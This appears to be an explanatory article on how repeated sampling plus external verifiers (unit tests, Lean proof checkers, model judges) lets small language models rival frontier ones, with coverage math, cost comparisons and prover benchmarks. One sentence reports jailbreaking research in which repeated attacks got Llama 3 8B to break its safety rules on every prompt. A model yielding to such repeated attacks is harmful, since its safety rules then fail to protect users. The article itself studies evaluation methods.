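# When external verification lets weaker models match frontier models

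## How sampling, checking and shared errors decide what a weak model can do

Developers usually run language models with some randomness, so a model that fails a problem on one attempt may solve it on the next. Repeated sampling takes advantage of this by giving the model the same problem many times and using something outside the model, such as a set of software tests, to pick out an answer that works. A small, cheap model used this way can sometimes match a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. At other times, the extra attempts only produce more wrong answers, some of them convincing. Knowing which to expect is useful to anyone choosing a model or predicting how fast a new AI capability will spread beyond the few companies that can afford to build the largest systems.

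The trade is between *training compute*, the arithmetic used to make a model, and *inference compute*, the arithmetic used to produce its answers. Researchers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) credited training compute with steadily driving earlier progress and observed that users often allowed a model only one attempt at a problem. That has changed, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes drawing many candidate answers and keeping one as standard practice. Since a larger model uses more compute per answer, many attempts by a small model can use less than a single attempt by a large one.

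### One function, fifty attempts

Suppose a programmer needs a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced. Each problem gives the function's first line and a short description, and comes with an average of 7.7 unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct function must return. The programmer asks a cheap model for fifty versions, runs them all against the tests and keeps one that passes.

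The tests for this function are few and simple. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists two of them as an example of insufficient testing. The lists [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] must give [2,3], and [4,3,2,8] and an empty list must give an empty list. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduce a version by ChatGPT that passes HumanEval's tests for the problem but is still wrong. It finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line turns the result into a set, which does not keep its elements in order. The order happens to survive on the lists in the tests, but not on [6,8,1] and [6,8,1], where the answer should be [1,6,8].

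The *generator* is the model that writes the versions. The *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores an answer independently of the generator's own judgement; here it is the test suite. A generator's *single-attempt accuracy*, p, is the probability that one answer from it is correct. A model is *weak* on a task if p is low and *strong* if p is high. Weak models have usually been trained with less compute, but the same model may be weak at proofs and strong at Python.

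If each attempt at a problem is independent and has probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and k at 50, this is about 92%. Over a set of problems, the share with at least one correct attempt is called the *sample coverage*, or pass@k. Coverage grows more slowly with k than the formula predicts from the model's average accuracy, because the average hides the problems that the model almost never solves.

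A verifier's *true acceptance rate*, s, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A low s mostly costs money, since the user can keep sampling until a correct answer is accepted. A high f does more harm because it makes the accepted answers less reliable. If 10 of 100 versions are correct, and the tests accept all 10 along with a tenth of the wrong ones, 19 versions pass and nine of them are wrong. The *accuracy after checking*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is then just over half. Drawing a thousand versions doesn't change that share, which causes the accuracy ceiling that *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes for incomplete tests.

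Tests pass or fail each answer separately. Other verifiers score answers, and the user draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. Stroebl and colleagues call this ranking and distinguish it from verification. Ranking returns an answer even when all n are bad, whereas a verifier that can reject answers may reject them all. *Majority vote* uses no verifier and returns the most common answer. It suits questions that end in a number or a short phrase, but it is awkward for programs, because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing.

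### "Coverage" and "matching" each have two meanings

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" to mean sample coverage, a property of the generator and the number of attempts. Software testers use the same word for a property of the verifier. For example, *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) defines fault coverage as the share of known wrong solutions that a set of tests exposes. A safer name for this second idea is *verifier coverage*, the share of all the ways an answer can be wrong that the verifier can detect. The two are independent, so fifty versions of the list function may well include a correct one, which is good sample coverage, while the tests miss every ordering mistake that their short lists don't trigger.

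Verifier coverage is hard to measure because it requires a collection of wrong answers to test the verifier on. These can be real, such as failed submissions to programming contests, or manufactured. In mutation testing, which Liu and colleagues use, a tool makes many copies of a correct program, plants one small bug in each (such as changing "<" to "≤") and counts how many copies the tests catch. Many evaluations instead report the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, which is easier to measure. But as *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out, a suite can run every line of a program without checking anything substantial about what the program does.

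"Matching" a strong model is equally ambiguous. It can mean equal accuracy over all questions, counting a question as a failure if the system finds no acceptable answer. Brown and colleagues compare models this way. It can also mean equal accuracy on the answers the system delivers, with the system abstaining on the rest. Stroebl and colleagues use this second meaning when they compare a strong model's single attempts with only the weak model's answers that passed the tests.

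*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much these can differ. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the other, but it gives a right answer to only 4.95%, against 72%. (Work on abstention also uses the term "coverage", but for the share of questions answered.) Which figure matters depends on the job. Someone looking for any one exploitable flaw in a large body of software can accept that most attempts will produce nothing, but an office that has to process every claim it receives can't leave most of them unanswered. Zhang and colleagues also argue that such comparisons should hold the share of answered questions fixed, since the bolder model might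 reach 99% as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. The same caution applies when comparing weak and strong models, because a test in which only the weak model may abstain makes it look better than it is.

### Three conditions for substitution

A weak model can stand in for a strong one only if at least one of its attempts is correct, the verifier recognises that correct answer, and the attempts, models and verifiers don't share errors that defeat the purpose of using several.

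A verifier can select a correct answer only if the model produces one. Brown and colleagues note that with unlimited attempts, a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will eventually do so. But budgets are finite, and a chance of one in a trillion is for practical purposes zero. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, describe such blind spots, where further sampling gains nothing and even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to select. They call this proposal failure, as opposed to selection failure, in which the model produces a correct answer but the system returns another.

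Recognising a correct answer is a separate problem from generating one, and more sampling does not help with it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which a generator picks at random from many options, all of them good except one, and nothing indicates which one is bad. Almost every attempt is good, but no number of attempts reveals which option to avoid. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as running a program or checking a proof. It can be weak. A judge that picks the better of two answers only slightly more often than chance can become reliable if the user repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority vote, provided that the judge's mistakes are independent across comparisons.

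The third condition matters here because using more attempts, models or judges improves reliability on the assumption that they fail in different places, and often they don't. According to Iyengar, different generators tend to fail on the same hard questions, and one plausible wrong answer tends to fool every judge. A generator and verifier can also share an error. A model that writes both a function and its tests may misread the function's description the same way both times, in which case the incorrect function will pass.

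Iyengar writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability that the system selects it if one exists. Shared errors lower these two probabilities, but they deserve a separate condition because the usual measurements miss them. The accuracy of every model in a pool and the two acceptance rates of every judge don't show how often they will all be wrong together. Software engineers met this problem decades before language models, in programs that separate teams had written to the same specification, and most of the theory of shared failures comes from that work.

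How much harm a shared error does depends on how the user chooses an answer from the pool. Voting is vulnerable to models that give the *same* wrong answer, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. With a good verifier, identical mistakes are no worse than different ones, but there is no correct answer to select if every model in the pool gets the question wrong.

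### What each kind of verifier can certify

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one because the producer has to search through many candidates and the checker has to look at only one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a while to solve and moments to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the only gap between the two is the work of searching. Whether such search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question. But checking can also be harder than producing. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

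Some answers are easy to judge but still lack a reliable verifier. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates aesthetic gaps between judging and producing an answer from factual ones (recognising the name of a capital city is easier than recalling it) and computational ones, like the sudoku. Readers can recognise great prose that they could never write, but a verifier has no objective measure to apply.

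The verifiers in common use differ in what an acceptance establishes. From the firmest to the weakest:

| Verifier | What an acceptance establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | The statement may not express what its author meant |
| Execution or crash test | The program did a particular thing on a particular input | The event may not matter in practice |
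| Unit tests | The outputs are right on the listed inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Trained scorer | The answer resembles answers labelled correct | Wrong answers that look like right ones |
| Model acting as judge | Another model approved the answer | Whatever that model overlooks or favours |
| Agreement between models | Several models gave the same answer | Any error they have in common |

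This order ranks the kinds of check by what each can certify at its best, and a carelessly written test suite may well accept more wrong answers than a good judge would.

Proof checkers come first in the table because their false acceptance rate is close to zero for the formal statement itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean, a widely used checker, can settle whether a theorem has a valid proof but not what the theorem means. The manual groups AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed with deliberately malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool that compares the proof with a statement written separately in a trusted setting, then runs several independently written checkers on it. This still assumes, among other things, that no single bug affects all the checkers, so a shared failure is unlikely but possible even here.

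Crash tests rank above unit tests because a single run can settle the user's whole claim, that a certain input makes a program crash. Passing a unit test settles only what happened on the tested input, but the user wants to know how the program behaves on all the others. A crash test is just as limited when the user wants to show that a program never crashes, since a program that has not crashed yet may crash later.

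The methods ranked below unit tests in the table don't check answers directly against the facts of the case. Trained scorers are models that have learned from labelled examples to rate answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides them into outcome reward models, which rate only the final answer, and process reward models, which rate each step of the reasoning. A model acting as a judge works from a prompt, without this special training. The survey reports that such judges often do worse than trained scorers on reasoning tasks, so the table places them lower, though the order of these two is the least certain in the table. Judges also have known biases. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) cites research on position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, and on self-enhancement bias, where a model favours its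 own output.

Agreement comes last because it doesn't involve checking the answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of ten model judges, eight of which prefer the same response. If three of those eight share a blind spot, their votes provide less independent evidence than the count suggests, and the tally alone doesn't show this.

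## Repeated sampling with automatic tests: the Large Language Monkeys experiment

Repeated sampling was already an old idea in 2024. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, had kept improving with up to a million attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues systematically measured the effect of repeated sampling across five tasks and many models, and most later work on trading off attempts against model size builds on their results. The title "Large Language Monkeys" refers to the monkey that, typing at random forever, eventually produces the works of Shakespeare.

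Three of the five tasks come with an automatic verifier. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 math problems written in the formal language Lean, so a proof checker can check every attempt. CodeContests has programming competition problems with test cases hidden from the model. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues (mostly bug reports) from real software projects on GitHub, and an attempt succeeds if the edited code passes the project's tests. The other two tasks use 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 harder ones from MATH. Both have an answer key for grading but no tool that could check an answer in real use.

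The experiment mainly used two versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. They have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than Llama 3 could take, so for that benchmark the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, gave it software for browsing and editing code, and stopped at 250 attempts per problem to limit the cost.

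With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models on every task they tried, but with enough attempts, the sample coverage of all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. In the best-known result, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

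The 56% result relied on a very convenient verifier, because the same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them. A programmer facing a new bug often has no test for a correct fix and has to write one first. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests also gave inconsistent outcomes on the same code, though leaving those issues out hardly changed the results. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems, at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests. Wrong programs can also pass, as happened with the list function in HumanEval.

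Brown and colleagues also compared the price of five attempts by DeepSeek's model with that of one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same editing software for every model. DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and Claude solved 26.7% for $51. Excluding the cost of running tests, each solved issue cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek's model, 54 cents with GPT-4o and 64 cents with Claude.

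At equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on MiniF2F-MATH, GSM8K and MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. Results for very weak models varied even more. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved no problems. The team guesses that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

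### Correct answers that a vote cannot find

On GSM8K and MATH, a user without the answer key would not know which attempt was right, so the team tried three ways of choosing: a majority vote, best-of-n with a trained scorer, and a majority vote weighted by the scores. On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

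In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting stops improving. As attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Voting can therefore never solve more than the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and it reaches that level within a few dozen attempts. A correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts raises coverage but doesn't change which answer wins the vote.

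Lucky guesses might also explain some of the high coverage on these two tasks, since many of the answers are short numbers and the models get 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's correct GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems it rarely solved. This is evidence against guessing by that model on the easier of the two datasets, but it provides little evidence about Pythia-160M, a model fifty times smaller, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. Guessing probably accounts for part of that rise.

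### From one problem to a whole benchmark

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the coverage formula. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%.

Benchmarks with the same average accuracy can have quite different coverage. Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, so the average is still 1%. Then 300 attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, and coverage can't exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes. Applying the formula to the average would have predicted 95%. Bay and Yearick prove that, in general, coverage approaches one minus the share of problems the model never solves, and that the formula applied to average accuracy gives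 only an upper bound on coverage.

Most benchmarks have a spread of difficulties between these extremes, and the spread changes the shape of the curve. On any single problem, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, the unsolved share falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to reconcile these two patterns in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

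Their explanation is a tail of very hard problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose single-attempt success rate, p, is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts mostly adds problems that the model solves between once in 100 and once in 1,000 tries, so progress depends on how many such problems there are. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Real benchmarks can have many more problems with p near zero. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b at 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

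Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this kind of tail produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law requires such a tail. They found the predicted shape in the Pythia results on MATH. They also explained an exception from research on jailbreaking, or getting models to break their safety rules. Repeated attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

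Such a curve may not predict coverage at budgets that nobody has tried. *Large Language Monkeys* fits curves of this family, and the fit on MiniF2F-MATH is visibly poor. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem do not determine coverage at any larger number of attempts, even if the benchmark has unlimited problems, unless the forecaster assumes something about how difficulty is distributed. For example, a model that fails a problem 100 times in a row may have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, in which case a few thousand more attempts will probably solve it, or it may have no chance at all.

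All of this assumes a reliable verifier. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze selection with an imperfect scorer. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring wrong one, and extra attempts raise both maximum scores. When the scores of correct and wrong attempts each follow a bell curve, the chance of failure falls polynomially at best, even on a single problem, whereas it would fall exponentially with a perfect verifier.

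Accuracy can also go down. The largest of many draws depends more on how widely the scores vary than on their average, so if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates. The two maxima draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.4 for wrong answers, this happens at about 23 attempts. With 1.2 in place of 1.4, it takes about 270,000. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows how strongly the useful number of attempts can depend on a detail of the scorer that average scores do not reveal.

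### When the weak model is cheaper

With a reliable verifier, a user can stop at the first accepted answer. A model with accuracy p needs 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs c and a check costs v, a correct answer costs (c + v)/p. For a strong model with price C and accuracy P, it costs (C + v)/P, so the weak model is cheaper when

(c + v)/p < (C + v)/P.

Without the price of checking, this is the "cost-of-pass" that Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use to compare models in *Cost-of-Pass*. It is infinite when p is zero.

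Suppose a weak model costs $0.01 per attempt, a strong model costs $0.50 per attempt and is right 80% of the time, and checking each answer costs $0.002. Each correct answer from the strong model then costs $0.502/0.8, or about $0.63. If the weak model is right 5% of the time, each of its correct answers costs $0.012/0.05, or $0.24, so it is much cheaper. If it is right 1% of the time, each costs $1.20, and the strong model is cheaper. The two cost the same per correct answer when the weak model's accuracy is about 1.9%.

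Expensive checks favour the strong model, because the weak one needs more of them per correct answer. In this example the weak model is 5% accurate, so it needs twenty checks per correct answer and loses its advantage once a check costs more than about 2.3 cents. A long simulation or a few minutes of an expert's time costs far more than that, though a unit test that runs in a second costs far less.

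At real prices, task difficulty affects which model is cheaper to use, as the rule predicts. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of solving a problem when the user has one model and can also pay a human expert. For adding two-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B cost about a twentieth as much as o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, the expected cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini, because the smaller model left much more work for the expert.

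The rule applies to each problem separately, and users rarely know p in advance. They can instead try the small model first and move to a large one only when necessary. Zhou and Sviridov (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested 36 downloadable models on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of GitHub issues. The small models did well on easy and medium tasks and fell short mainly on the hard ones. Starting with a small model saved 16.4% of computing time over the whole benchmark without loss of accuracy, nearly as much as if the right model for each task had been known beforehand.

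### Extra attempts against a larger model

Prices reflect profit margins and discounts as well as computing costs, so some researchers compare models at equal compute instead. Snell, Lee and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra compute at inference on the MATH benchmark and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, counting both training and inference compute.

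A model M times larger costs M times as much both to train and to run. If the small model gets the whole difference as extra inference, it can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute, where R is the amount of text the model will generate in use divided by the amount it saw in training. The 3 appears because training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), while generating text takes two. The study used R values of 0.16, 0.79 and 22. With M at 14, these allow the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its usual compute.

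Extra inference generally gave better results on easy and medium questions and when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and often when R was high. Someone who downloads a finished model spends no compute on training it, so the multiple is 14, which is close to the least favourable case for the small model.

The result is hard to carry over to automatic tests for two reasons. A trained scorer selected among the small model's answers, so some of the failures may have occurred because the scorer passed over a correct answer. The team also used 2,048 attempts at each question, along with the correct answers, to sort the questions by difficulty, and did not count that compute. Both matter less for the hardest questions, where the model seldom produced a correct answer to select.

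Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Kinetics* to counting only FLOP. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and for each new token the chip has to read a stored record of all the earlier ones. This record does not shrink in proportion to the model. For 32,000 tokens, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes for Qwen3-0.6B, almost three times the size of the model itself, but only 8 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B, which has about fifty times as many parameters.

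Including this memory traffic changed the team's ranking on AIME 2024. When the team counted only FLOPs, many attempts by small Qwen3 models were the most efficient way to reach high coverage. With memory traffic included, it was better to move up to a model of about 14 billion parameters before adding more attempts. In another family of reasoning models, based on DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7 billion. These comparisons assumed a perfect verifier, so poor selection cannot explain the results. The results do depend on the attention method, because extra attempts take far fewer resources with methods that read only part of the record.

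*CliffCompaction* (2026) found the same sensitivity in agents, which work on a task over many steps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three attempts per task by Kimi K2.6 cost $91.65, while one run of a higher-scoring proprietary model cost $65. When the researchers condensed the agent's record of its earlier steps, the three attempts cost $58.01 and matched Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest proprietary model tested.

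Developers can also train a model with repeated sampling in mind. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, training data and number of attempts together under fixed budgets. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They checked this prediction by training such models, but all had under a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation.

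Strong models can use repeated sampling too. Brown and colleagues found that models in the same family needed about the same multiple of attempts to raise coverage from one level to another. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that on HumanEval, extra attempts helped models trained with more compute more. Comparing many attempts by a weak model with one attempt by a strong one therefore understates what a buyer could get from the strong model.

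Results for reasoning models point both ways. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that small reasoning models with carefully tuned search beat frontier reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks. The broadest recent test is less favourable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared five cheap reasoning models with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 on 350 tasks, charging for every model call, including those that selected an answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the cheap models in all four areas:

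| Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 57 solved, $0.10 per task | 52 solved, $0.18 per task |
| Contest programming (100) | 93 solved, $0.03 per task | 99 solved, $0.01 per task |
| Office-style work in apps (160) | 148 solved, $0.10 per task | 82 solved, $0.02 per task |
| Command-line work (30) | 13 solved, $1.93 per task | 3 solved, $0.31 per task |

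In programming, Flash scored 99 with a single attempt. Opus also scored 99 once the team supplied a missing software library, so Flash matched it at about half the price. The weaker cheap models did gain from sampling. Drawing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the example tests in the problem statement raised GLM-5 from 66 to 81 and GPT-OSS-120B from 91 to 97. Across the five models, this method fixed 31 failures and caused no new ones.

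The same tests were much better than a model at choosing correct programs. Given three programs per problem from each of the five models, the example tests selected a correct one in 453 of the 457 cases where one existed. Asking the model to judge its own candidates gave only 376 correct submissions, partly because the judging step often returned no choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, still fewer than with the tests and at greater cost.

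In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, Flash with three attempts and a judge solved five fewer problems than Opus and cost more, though at DeepSeek's off-peak rates it cost slightly less. Yang and colleagues never drew more than three candidates per problem, so their results do not show what hundreds of attempts with a good verifier would achieve. In the app and command-line tasks, every action changed the environment and the agent could not start again, so the cheap models could draft several plans but carry out only one. None of the methods raised their average score on these tasks.

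## Proof checkers: small theorem provers against large ones

Tests can accept a wrong program, so a weak model's high score may include wrong programs that passed. Lean, the proof checker that Brown and colleagues used for one of their five tasks, removes most of that doubt. If a small model's proof passes, the model has proved the formal statement, so its score is directly comparable to a large model's.

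### What Lean checks

In Lean, a theorem statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, give a small example: for natural numbers a and b, if b = 0, then a − b = a. To prove this, one uses a, b and the assumption that b = 0 to build an object of type "a − b = a". People usually write tactics instead of writing the object itself. Tactics are commands such as "rewrite using this equation" or "split into cases". Each tactic fills a hole in the object and may leave smaller holes, which Lean lists as open goals. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

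A core program called the kernel then checks that the finished object has the right type. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible the reasoning looks. A wrong proof of the formal statement can pass only if the checker has a bug, which is why Lean's false acceptance rate is so low.

Lean's low rate of accepting wrong proofs matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts. A verifier that accepted one wrong proof in a thousand would pass about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. With Lean, the user can run all 10,000 attempts and trust the one that passes.

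The software around the kernel is less dependable. An older version of the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software apply tactics one at a time, accepted 12 wrong proofs from Kripner and Straka's prover. That version did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel. Lean itself rejects the one they print, and they rechecked all their reported proofs with Lean directly. Evaluations also have to exclude proofs that contain "sorry", a keyword that marks an unproved gap, and proofs of an altered theorem.

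In practice, Lean accepts fewer than 100% of valid proofs because users put a time limit on each check. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58.1% of the timed-out proofs that finished under a longer limit were valid. Only 3.6% of candidates had timed out, so the loss was small. However, the checks are slow. Scoring 1,024 proofs took 64 Lean processes about seven minutes, or 40% of the time for a training step.

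To save time, the team trained models to predict Lean's verdict. The default version was right 87.8% of the time, but its published error rates imply that it accepted nearly one invalid proof in five. It was accurate enough to help train a prover, but using it as the final check would bring back the false acceptances that Lean prevents.

### Propose, compile, read the error, try again

Lean also reports where a failed proof went wrong. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) built a search system around these reports and tested it with two cheap general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, without training either. One of its logged examples is a competition problem that asks for a proof that any whole number greater than 10 that is both a perfect square and a perfect cube is at least 64.

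Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed that n was less than 64 and wrote n = x² = t³. It then stated that x < 8 and t < 4, which would leave only a few values to check. Lean accepted the first bound, but the automatic tactic the model chose for the second failed. All five initial attempts failed at this step. Lean's message gave the line and the goal still unproved there, so the system kept the accepted steps, showed the model the failed one and asked for new endings. In one of these, the model showed that if t were at least 4, t³ would be at least 64, which contradicts the assumption. Lean accepted the completed proof.

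If a model cites a theorem that does not exist, Lean reports an unknown name, and VERITAS then searches Mathlib, Lean's main library, for similar names.

The team compared VERITAS with three other ways of continuing after five failed attempts, all of which it reimplemented itself. The benchmark was the 244-problem test half of miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school competition problems written in Lean. Costs are for the whole benchmark and exclude the initial attempts:

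| Method | Haiku 5.5: solved | Search cost | GPT-6 Luna: solved | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 136 | none | 118 | none |
| Five attempts | 175 | none | 149 | none |
| Proof sketches, model sees no Lean feedback | 177 | $1.87 | 153 | $2.69 |
| Whole proofs, with written reflection on errors | 205 | $2.48 | 186 | $2.85 |
| One tactic at a time, with backtracking | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
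| VERITAS | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |

Luna, the weaker model, gained more from the search than Haiku did. It was 26 problems behind Haiku after five attempts and 10 behind after the search. VERITAS's lead over the tactic-by-tactic method is within noise for Haiku, but VERITAS costs a third as much.

Reading Lean's error messages explains only part of the gain. The search can try up to 60 more candidates per problem, so comparing it with five attempts also measures the effect of making more attempts. When the team removed components one at a time, the error messages accounted for four or five problems, and continuing beyond the first round of search for 8 to 13. Fixed automatic tactics, with no model involved, completed 12 of the 37 extra proofs for Haiku and 25 of the 53 for Luna.

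### Four billion parameters against 671 billion

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised 4-billion-parameter prover that solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised prover with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% with the same number of attempts. The smaller model also did better when both had more attempts, solving 89.8% with 2,048 per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% with 8,192.

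The gap at 32 attempts is nine problems. DeepSeek's score comes from its own paper, and Leang and colleagues used a release of miniF2F with several corrected statements, so differences in the test may account for some of the gap. Memorisation does not seem to explain the small model's score, which fell by only 2.9 points on altered versions of the same problems. However, a similar method of altering problems had produced part of the model's training data.

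PutnamBench is much harder. It has 672 problems from an American university competition, and here Leang and colleagues report results for their 32-billion-parameter model:

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Solved, of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 64 | 59 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 2,048 | 93 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, correcting its errors | 32 | 57 |
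| Goedel-Prover-V2, correcting its errors | 184 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 | 47 |

Solving 93 problems was the best open-source result in the comparison, but it left 86% of the problems unsolved, and the last 64-fold increase in attempts did not quite double the score. Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, had solved 331 with an unknown amount of compute. Both systems write proofs in Lean, so a better checker would not close the gap between them.

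The attempts in the table don't all take the same amount of computation. Goedel-Prover-V2, another open prover, uses Lean's errors to correct a failed proof in up to three rounds, and each round lengthens the text it has to process. By Leang and colleagues' rough measure, 184 such attempts take slightly more processing than 1,024 fresh starts by Pythagoras-Prover, which solved 88 problems to Goedel's 86. Correction uses information from the failed proof that a fresh start doesn't, but it can also carry an early logical mistake through every later round.

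### The source of the small model's advantage

Pythagoras-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the same kind of verifier and had 32 attempts each, so neither the verifier nor repeated sampling explains why the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model did better. It may be the stronger model on this benchmark because of its training.

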